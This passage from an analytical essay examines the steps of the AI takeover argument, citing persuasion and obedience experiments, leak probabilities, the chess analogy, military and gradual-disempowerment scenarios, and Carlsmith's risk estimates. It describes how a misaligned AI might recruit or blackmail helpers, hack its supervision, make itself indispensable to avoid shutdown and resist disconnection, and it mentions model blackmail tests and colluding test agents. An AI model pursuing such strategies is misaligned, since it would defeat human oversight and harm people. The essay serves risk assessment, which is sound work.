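Researchers have studied persuasion more thoroughly than the other motives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less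 than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

By 2026, AI models could persuade people better than experts could in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 such conversations. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

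The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The people on the other side also had trouble telling its true claims from its false ones.

Five to ten months later, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so an AI that relied on argument would have to keep persuading people.

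Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), describes two experiments in which 14,779 people could sign real petitions with their name and email address. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So an AI looking for helpers would probably do better to find people who already partly agree with it than to convert its opponents.

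Evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give money is mixed. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional fundraiser. But Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that donations did not differ between people who had consulted a chatbot, another person or nobody, even though participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. This may be because the AI in the first study had instructions to get donations, while the chatbots in the second were acting as advisers.

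In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For some of them, over eight weeks, the chatbot slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of these users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, close to nothing, compared with 0.36 after one open conversation on the subject.

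So a hidden campaign to change what the public thinks looks difficult, at least with a chatbot that waits for an opportunity. Recruiting is easier, because it can work even if nearly everyone refuses. If an AI approached ten million people and persuaded one in 10,000, it would have 1,000 helpers. These experiments don't show that even one in 10,000 would agree to something dangerous or seriously harmful, since the most anyone gave up was a little money, some time and an email address.

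### Orders and bad advice

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to continue. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland repeated the experiment with a robot giving the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator, the same share as in a group that took orders from a professor.

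Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Participants may also have trusted the university scientists running the study to prevent any real harm. If so, the experiment shows that people obey an institution that gives orders through a robot. That would still be relevant to the shipping agent, which represents a company.

Robots have done worse in other settings. When researchers asked people to rename thousands of computer files, 86% of those supervised by a human carried on until the time was up, but only 46% of those supervised by a small robot did. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) replicated and extended this kind of test in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, and people also showed a significant level of obedience to their humanoid robot. In experiments on office decisions, people were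 less willing to follow an unethical instruction, such as cutting a single parent's pay more than other people's, when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. People seem to give machines no special authority, and sometimes less than they would give a person.

Bad advice may be more effective than an order. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, with more pay for higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People given no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. Those who first read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie reported 4.59. Telling people an AI had written the advice made no difference, and advice to be honest had no effect. The AI was GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's.

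People also profited from following the dishonest advice. It gave them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do, which is easier than getting them to act against their interests. Explanations seem to matter too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, an AI's recommendation influenced people's judgements about as much as human social pressure did if the AI explained its recommendation, and less if it didn't.

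An agent with a plan that harms everyone could look for people who would gain from one part of it and give them a justification for helping. For example, an accountant who wants a bonus may need only a plausible argument that a payment is normal to approve it.

### Attachment

Some people would help an AI because they are fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it.

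These users campaigned openly and without pay to stop a company from switching off a program. As far as anyone knows, the program hadn't asked them to. A misaligned agent that did ask, after years of talking to millions of people, might get much more help. But the campaigners were a small minority of ChatGPT's users, broke no laws, and eventually lost.

Suri and colleagues found a hint of the same motive in their coin experiment. Participants who felt closer to whoever had set the rule, whether a person or ChatGPT, were more willing to follow it when they expected others to. This is only a correlation, and feeling close to a rule-setter is much weaker than love. Companies that sell AI companions have a commercial reason to strengthen such feelings. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and then rated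 how its reply made them feel.

People who help an AI because they are attached to it have less reason to go to the police than people who help it for pay. But those who love a program for its kindness might turn against it if it asked them to hurt someone.

### Threats

In the blackmail experiments, models threatened fictional people. Nobody has measured how often real people would give in to an AI.

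An AI could carry out some threats alone, such as publishing someone's secret by email. It would need people to carry out physical threats, so it would first have to build the kind of authority the don has.

Blackmail also has limited power. A victim who would lose $5,000 if a secret came out has no reason to pay $10,000, or risk ten years in prison, to keep it hidden. Like the leader in Myerson's model, a blackmailer can't make a credible promise to stop making demands, because the secret is just as useful after the first payment. Unlike a courier with a parcel, the victim also knows that someone is committing a crime and strongly wants them caught. Threats are therefore better suited to getting small favours from a few well-placed people than to running a large workforce.

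### Would a large plot leak?

The main objection to step 5 is that secret plots involving many people tend to come out. To see how strong it is, suppose that n helpers know what they are part of, and that each of them independently has a chance q of reporting it. One helper stays silent with probability 1 − q, so the chance that nobody reports is

$$(1-q)^n$$

| Chance that each helper reports | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
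|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost zero |

If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting, a plot with 100 informed helpers stays secret about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost never does. The risk of a leak also grows with time. If 1% is the chance per year, a plot with 100 helpers is as likely to leak over ten years as one with 1,000 helpers is over one year.

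Nobody knows the value of q, and it would vary with the helper's motive. It would probably be low for people who believe in the AI or love it, and high for people it is blackmailing. Helpers also don't decide independently. Each guard in the earlier example obeys because the others do, which keeps q low until something changes their expectations. Many might then come forward at once.

A report also has to be followed up to expose the plot. If the police or the press follow up only one report in ten, a helper with a 1% chance of reporting has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, and a plot with 1,000 helpers again has a 37% chance of staying secret.

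Even with these allowances, this is a good objection to the conspiracy in Elkus's essay, in which a mastermind bribes and blackmails a large network of officials. An AI could keep a small group of informed helpers secret for a while, but it could not count on thousands staying quiet for years.

### Helpers with nothing to report

The usual reply is that most helpers wouldn't be conspirators. The n in the formula counts only people who know about the conspiracy, and a courier who delivers an ordinary parcel knows nothing worth reporting. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel, Shulman says that an AI with stolen money could hire people online under false pretenses. He adds that even tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't pay for an army on the scale of a nation's.

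Shulman puts more weight on work that people do openly. In his main scenario, AI systems have secretly gained control of the computers people use to supervise them. Everything seems to be going well, so companies and governments keep building data centres, factories and robots with the systems' help. The workers are lawfully employed, their managers approve of the work, and the public can read about it in the news. No employee could expose the plot, because no human knows about it.

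Both versions of the reply have weaknesses. Harmless-looking parts have to be put together somewhere, and the finished thing may be recognizable. Investigators don't need an informant if a supplier, a bank or a customs officer notices an odd order. And workers who don't know what their work is for can't correct the AI's mistakes the way the baristas in Stockholm did.

Open work avoids most of these problems, but it depends on people continuing to approve. Owners can cancel a project and governments can ban it, as long as they still have the power. Shulman's scenario also assumes that the AI systems have already defeated their supervision without anyone noticing. That is a claim about computer security and steps 3 and 4 (mismatch and power), so evidence about human obedience can't establish it.

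The agent also can't rely on people's ignorance if it ever needs them to take its side openly. In the shipping example, dock crews can load ships for years without questioning it. But once the directors have voted to remove the agent, the technicians have to decide knowingly whether to disconnect it. Pay, fear or affection might keep some of them loyal. Each would also be guessing what the others would do, as Hume's guards did, and if enough of them expected the rest to side with the directors, the agent would lose control of them all. Their change of mind would come too late if the agent had already replaced them with robots.

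## Could people still refuse, switch it off or win a conflict?

Suppose the shipping company's technicians side with the directors and start unplugging the AI. Step 6 (failed resistance) is the claim that an agent much more capable than people would have prepared for that moment. Step 7 (lasting control) is the claim that it would then make a second attempt impossible. People who accept these steps often can't say what the preparations would be, and many of them think they don't have to, based on the most abstract inference in the argument.

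### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky's original version, in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, is about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky couldn't predict Kasparov's next move. He could only guess the best move he could find himself, and he would have guessed the same move for a lesser grandmaster. So his belief that Kasparov was the better player affected the result he predicted but not the moves. One can predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of the steps in between, according to a passage discussed in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*.

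The current version, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* from If Anyone Builds It, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 instead of Kasparov and extends the point beyond chess. As an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

Chess ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game (1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw) is

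$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

We can predict chess results from the players' ratings without knowing any of the moves. A player rated 100 points below their opponent can expect to score 36% of the available points, and one rated 400 below about 9%. An amateur rated 1,100 playing a version of Stockfish rated 3,549 can expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games.

One reader of the rerun objected that the same is true of coins, which aren't intelligent. You can't predict any one toss, but you can be confident that about half of many tosses will be heads. But to predict that, you only need the odds of each toss. To predict Kasparov's win, you have to know that he is trying to win and how good he is at it, which you learn from his past games. No AI has a record of takeovers, only of work in software, mathematics and persuasion, and the chess argument gives no reason to think that skill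 at those carries over to defeating governments.

### Is the world enough like chess?

Skill decides chess games because chess has far more lines of play than anyone can examine. Noughts and crosses has so few that a careful child can draw with any computer. The gap in skill also has to be large for the stronger player to win reliably, since a player rated 100 points lower still scores more than a third of the available points. Finally, the weaker player has to be limited to playing chess, because someone who could cut off the electricity to a chess program like Stockfish could stop it without being good at chess.

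Strategy can help in many areas, including law, engineering, hacking and politics, but even chess has positions where better strategy makes no difference. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes one in which White's extra pieces are useless because Black can keep moving his king safely for the rest of the game. People see at once that it is a draw, while Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. The post treats this as a curiosity, since Stockfish beats everyone anyway. Such positions matter more outside chess, where people partly choose the starting position.

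People also start with nearly all the resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* accepts that the program AlphaZero would easily beat all the world's grandmasters even if they worked together and took a day over each move, but concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Chess gives both sides equal forces, and the best program would lose to an ordinary amateur if it had only a king and three pawns against a full set. An AI agent that breaks away from its owners starts with no territory, no soldiers and no legal identity. Nobody has measured how large a material disadvantage a given gap in intelligence can overcome outside board games.

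AI does not yet have the lead over people that this argument assumes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But AI could gain that lead quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to the danger from AI, notes that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

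A program can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs by using a weakness that another program had found. People facing a hostile AI would presumably have AI on their side too, as Elkus argues in The New Atlantis, so the relevant gap is between the hostile AI and people assisted by their own AI. That gap would be much wider if their AI were also disloyal.

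The least secure of the three conditions is that people can't leave the game. People can still decline to build a system, keep it off a network or turn it off. The chess argument becomes strong only after they have lost those options, so how they would lose them needs a separate explanation.

When Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, he raised a version of the argument, saying that anyone who could describe how the AI would win would be as smart as the AI. Shulman replied that an ordinary board game player can know that great players build a strong position and later use it to make captures, without knowing the moves. In the same way, people can list the means open to an AI, such as hacking, controlling robots and bargaining with human factions, and ask how far each would get it. He added that if an outcome is quite likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch roughly how it could happen.

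### Does intelligence bring power?

The advantages claimed for AI are speed, numbers, coordination and better plans. A company running 10,000 copies of a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person would get 100,000 person-years of thought every year. It could add more copies by buying computers, whereas people take decades to train and can't be copied.

Coordination may matter most. Corporations are already more capable than any individual, but they don't rule the world. A reader's reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* gives reasons why AI might differ: employees have conflicting interests and can refuse to take part in anything objectionable, and large corporate conspiracies leak, whereas an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. The test agents that joined forces against Hugging Face in July lend this some support, though hundreds of others on the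 same test did not join. Copies of one system also share its blind spots, so a defence that works against one may work against all.

One objection is that very intelligent people rarely rule. Few heads of government, for example, are among the cleverest people in their countries. The usual reply is that people differ very little from one another in ability, so a better comparison is the gap between people and chimpanzees, which now survive only where people let them. But one unarmed person in a forest doesn't rule the chimpanzees there. People gained their power through tools, language and large numbers, built up over many generations. An AI would inherit much of their knowledge, because people have written it down, but not their tools.

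Elkus borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe the many obstacles a plan meets in practice. His best example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when public health agencies, universities and charities had enormous collective brainpower but still failed to get much of the American public to wear masks. Elkus objects that stories of AI takeover wrongly exempt the machine from friction, but he says that friction doesn't refute them. Friction could also hinder resistance to an AI, since its organizers would need the same public to cooperate.

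Experiments and factories also take time. Suppose a new weapon would take people ten years, five of them spent thinking and five spent waiting for test results, machine tools and deliveries. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast needs

$$\frac{5}{100} + 5 = 5.05 \text{ years}$$

and no increase in speed could get it below five. Better planning could shorten the waiting, for instance by getting more from each experiment or running many at once, but it can't eliminate it. During those years the AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and people who maintain both.

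People already use software that is far better than they are at particular jobs, and it doesn't control them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the main counterargument to the idea that people will lose control simply by being worse at making decisions. A route planner, for example, makes thousands of choices for a driver, who can ignore it and can easily tell whether the car has reached the right street. But the software that people use safely today mostly does work they can check, so its record is weak evidence about systems whose work they can't check. AI Impacts also quotes a comparison by Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest applicant from one who is good at interviews.

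### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think an AI could take over without any miraculous weapon cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which small groups far from home conquered empires of millions with fairly modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers in 1519, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men in 1532.

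The Spaniards also had many local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting at Tenochtitlan, after smallpox had swept through the city. Pizarro arrived near the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him. On this reading, the conquests were local wars in which a few foreigners gave one side enough of an advantage to win, then took most of the gains.

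The Spanish conquest of Mexico is therefore better evidence about the value of allies than about intelligence. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they defeated, but they had steel, horses, resistance to smallpox, and ships that could bring more men. They also had help from the Tlaxcalans, who had sensible reasons to give it but still ended up as subjects of the Spanish king. An AI could similarly support one country or faction against another, and one strategy Shulman discusses is offering technology to countries that collaborate.

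The famous cases are the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four survived. The precedent therefore shows that such a conquest can happen, but not that it usually does. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* objects that takeover stories have fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. The conquests support this objection, because neither can be explained without the rivalries among the people conquered.

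Later events in Peru resemble step 6 more closely than the battles do. The Spaniards crowned a young Inca noble, Manco, to rule on their behalf. By 1536 he had understood this, and he besieged them in Cuzco with an army many times the size of theirs. He couldn't take the city, and Spanish reinforcements were on their way.

### Seizing weapons, industry or leaders

In Shulman's scenario, AI systems secretly defeat their supervision, which is also the first half of a seizure of power. The decisive loss comes long before any fighting, because the software that trains, inspects and restricts AI systems runs on computers that those systems might learn to hack.

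The systems would still be vulnerable, because large data centres are few, easy to find and possible to destroy. The systems would therefore have a reason to stay hidden until they no longer depended on those data centres. Shulman expects distrust between the great powers to speed up the building of robots and weapons, since each would fear being defenceless against a rival with an automated army. The takeover could then consist of an automated army disobeying an order. He also discusses an earlier attempt, which would have to rely on methods that need more knowledge than equipment, such as hacking, theft or the threat of an engineered disease.

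The most detailed rebuttal is *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* by Jake Steckler (2026), who once commanded a US attack helicopter company. He divides the scenarios into three kinds: an AI could take over existing weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down. He thinks each is much harder than people in AI safety assume.

The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. Its aircraft, ships, tanks and guns are mostly locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, and he writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of the drones now called "AI-enabled" have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people have to switch them on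 or load them onto a catapult.

The military would become vulnerable only if it replaced much of this equipment with machines that don't exist yet, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects that the world would be much more alert to the risks of AI by the time such a change was complete.

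*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives another reason to expect delay. Commercial AI has succeeded under favourable institutional conditions that may be absent in war, where complexity and uncertainty have frustrated ambitious attempts at automation since the Cold War. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that national security leaders may consider it irresponsible to refuse a superior AI system, and that human oversight becomes impractical as operations get faster and more opaque. It suggests that each country might have to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

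Steckler's argument is stronger for any military that resembles today's. An AI that attacked in 2026 would face millions of armed people whose weapons it couldn't interfere with. But Shulman is describing a different military, which a largely automated economy might build in months, so they disagree mostly about how fast that could happen. Steckler's evidence on speed comes largely from peacetime purchasing, and armies change faster in wartime, but industrial growth as fast as Shulman expects has no precedent.

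Keeping equipment offline also protects the equipment better than the army that uses it, because an army needs fuel, spare parts, pay for its crews and orders its commanders can trust. An AI that controlled the networks couldn't fly offline helicopters, but it might leave their commanders unsure who was in charge or whom to fight. Steckler's third possibility, in which leaders tell their forces to stand down, depends more on this kind of confusion than on firepower.

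### Why control is a lower bar than extinction

A team at RAND, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They ignored whether it would want to. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

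Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Disease is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would.

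Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the key physical systems, get human help and hide what it was doing for long enough, and be able to keep going once there were no people to support it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could then take as long as it needed for anything else, including causing human extinction.

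The reply is right that control requires less than extinction. An AI seeking control doesn't need two of Vermeer's four conditions, the aim of extinction and, for as long as people keep working for it, independence from them. But the Dutch example makes control look easier than it is. The bombers supported an army that had already overrun much of the Netherlands. In the following months German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, but Britain, which had no German army on its soil, did not surrender. A threat works when people believe that resistance is hopeless, and an AI without soldiers would find it harder to convince them of that.

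The reply also accuses RAND of trying to guess a superintelligence's plan. This objection repeats the chess argument. Some readers complained that the reply offered no concrete alternative to the three methods RAND examined. By Shulman's standard, that complaint is fair, at least against anyone who calls extinction likely.

### Losing control without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI defeating them, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power. If they are right, human control could end without step 4 (power) or any hidden plan.

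Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, whose wages become the spending that companies compete for. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, every state would be in a similar position.

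Competition can bring this about even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its ministries and armies fears falling behind its rivals. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending money but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported in October 2026 that this may be the hardest scenario to stop.

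A simple model shows how reliability itself could weaken control. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people either keep abilities that don't depend on AI or rely on it entirely. Independence has a cost c, so independent people have slightly fewer children in normal generations. When the AI fails, which happens in a fraction q of generations, only the independent have any. If a share x of a population is independent, its long-run growth depends on x through

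$$(1-q)\ln(1-cx) + q\ln x$$

This expression is highest at x = q/c if q is smaller than c. If the penalty for independence is 20% and AI fails in 2% of generations, the fastest-growing population keeps 10% of its people independent. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, the share drops to 1%. The model also assumes that people's power to restrain AI is proportional to that share, so people are less able to control an AI that looks safer from day to day.

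Real societies don't have to leave this to natural selection. Governments pay for armies and grain reserves that are useless in most years, and they could pay for people who can run a port or a hospital without AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to technologies that threatened them. He points out that expectations alone can change events, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect to lose control might strike, organize or demand bans long before they lose it.

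Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions people would use to resist. This is plausible within one country, but it doesn't establish that resistance would fail everywhere, and Jedlička is right that they give conflict too small a role. But he also expects the fear of advanced AI to cause major disruption, whether or not the AI arrives.

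Early signs are hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and distinguishes it from simply following advice, which is often harmless. Relying on a chatbot counts as disempowerment if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. The paper separates these cases from the permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

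How much control people need is also disputed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Bales's three forms of disempowerment: AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A rich and comfortable population could still be disempowered in the third sense. The paper also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems.

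### Why not just switch it off?

Switching off a program that runs on one known machine is easy, and often the right thing to do. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, switching off an AI works as long as people can detect the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without causing something worse. Each condition can fail. The system may run in several countries at once, or its instructions may have been carried out before anyone objects.

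If a country depends heavily on an AI system, switching it off can do a lot of harm, even when it is technically simple. Suppose a takeover would do 100 units of harm to a country, and shutting down its main AI system would certainly prevent one. If the shutdown does 1 unit of harm, it is worth doing as soon as the chance of a takeover exceeds 1%. If the whole economy runs on the system and the shutdown does 50 units of harm, officials would need to think a takeover more likely than not to justify it. A misaligned agent that had become indispensable could therefore look suspicious and still avoid being shut down, as long as it kept the evidence against it inconclusive.

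Old systems that work without AI, like Steckler's floppy disks, are a nuisance in normal times but useful in a crisis, because they make shutting down the AI less disruptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends preserving such fallbacks by keeping human expertise and rehearsing the switch to manual operation. The fallback has to be independent, since a backup port system that relies on the same AI supplier would fail along with the main one.

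Having a plan also doesn't mean that people would carry it out. *Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay on AI and critical infrastructure, criticizes optimists for inventing pleasant options that nobody would choose in practice. It proposes to "play the video forward" from the present, without convenient miracles, and see what happens. For the off switch, the test is whether a hospital network or a stock exchange would shut down its main system for a week because of a suspicion, while its competitors kept theirs running. The same test applies to stories in which every rival AI cooperates and no soldier disobeys.

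### Would the loss be permanent?

Step 7 needs more than a successful takeover. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940, but armies from outside ended the occupation five years later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that even a long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Showing that requires explaining what would prevent each possible way of recovering.

Human rulers usually lose power because they die, because their guards desert them, or because a stronger state intervenes. An AI wouldn't age, and if its control were worldwide, no stronger state would be left to intervene. But people could still desert it by stopping work, for as long as it needed them to run its power stations and repair its machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.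 On both routes, an AI could keep control without people's cooperation only when robots could do all the essential work, including making more robots. This is the same as Vermeer's fourth condition.

An AI that got that far might still lose control to its own successors. To improve, it would have to build or train more capable systems and, like its makers at step 3 (mismatch), give the right goal to a system cleverer than itself. If it failed, the new systems might overthrow it, and people would not necessarily regain control.

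## How likely is the conclusion if every step has to hold?

Someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, then out of 100 possible futures, step 1 (capability) happens in 90, step 2 (goals) in 81, and step 7 (lasting control) in only 48. Step 7 happens in 21 futures if the chance at each step is 80%, and in 8 if it is 70%.

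If all seven steps are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 91% for lasting control to be as likely as not, and 98.5% for it to be 90% likely. Moderate disagreements about the steps also lead to large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives every step 50% ends up with 0.8%, about a sixtieth of the 48% reached by someone who gives every step 90%.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

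In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, with 2070 as the deadline. He thought there was a 65% chance that companies would be able to build capable systems that plan and are strategically aware by then, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them if companies could.

He gave a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to deploy. He expected that fully controlling a system's goals would be very difficult. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release.

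If all that held, he thought it 65% likely that some systems would seek power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage. His doubts came mainly from smaller accidents, which he expected to happen first and to make people more careful. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he gave just 40% to the damage growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Finally, he gave 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together:

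$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

That is about 5%. The seven-step chain ends before the last premise, so the closer figure for lasting control is 5.4%.

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he explained that low and high values for every premise gave results from 0.1% to 40%. He also worried that the picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% but did not publish new figures for the premises.

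### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump survived the first four, his chance was 25% by Silver's method, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to name the general mistake of splitting an event into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying until the event looks very unlikely.

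Yudkowsky blames three habits for making estimates too low when people multiply the probabilities of many stages. People forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the answer whatever the subject.

Invented numbers show how much the first habit can matter. Suppose that advanced AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and that nobody knows which. If it is hard, each of steps 3 to 6 has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A careful person who considers any one of these steps alone will say 50%, and four steps at 50% come to 6%. But once step 3 (mismatch) has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of step 4 (power) is 82%. By the same reasoning, step 5 (human hands) then has an 89% chance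 and step 6 (failed resistance) 90%. The correct product is

$$0.50 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \times 0.90 \approx 0.33$$

which is five times the naive answer.

Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional in this way, so he didn't make the mistake in its simple form. Yudkowsky argues that the mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him win them.

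Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He noted that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for an argument of n steps, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own numbers for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. When he then tried all six premises, he got 69%, eight points lower, even though his views were the same and he was watching for the effect.

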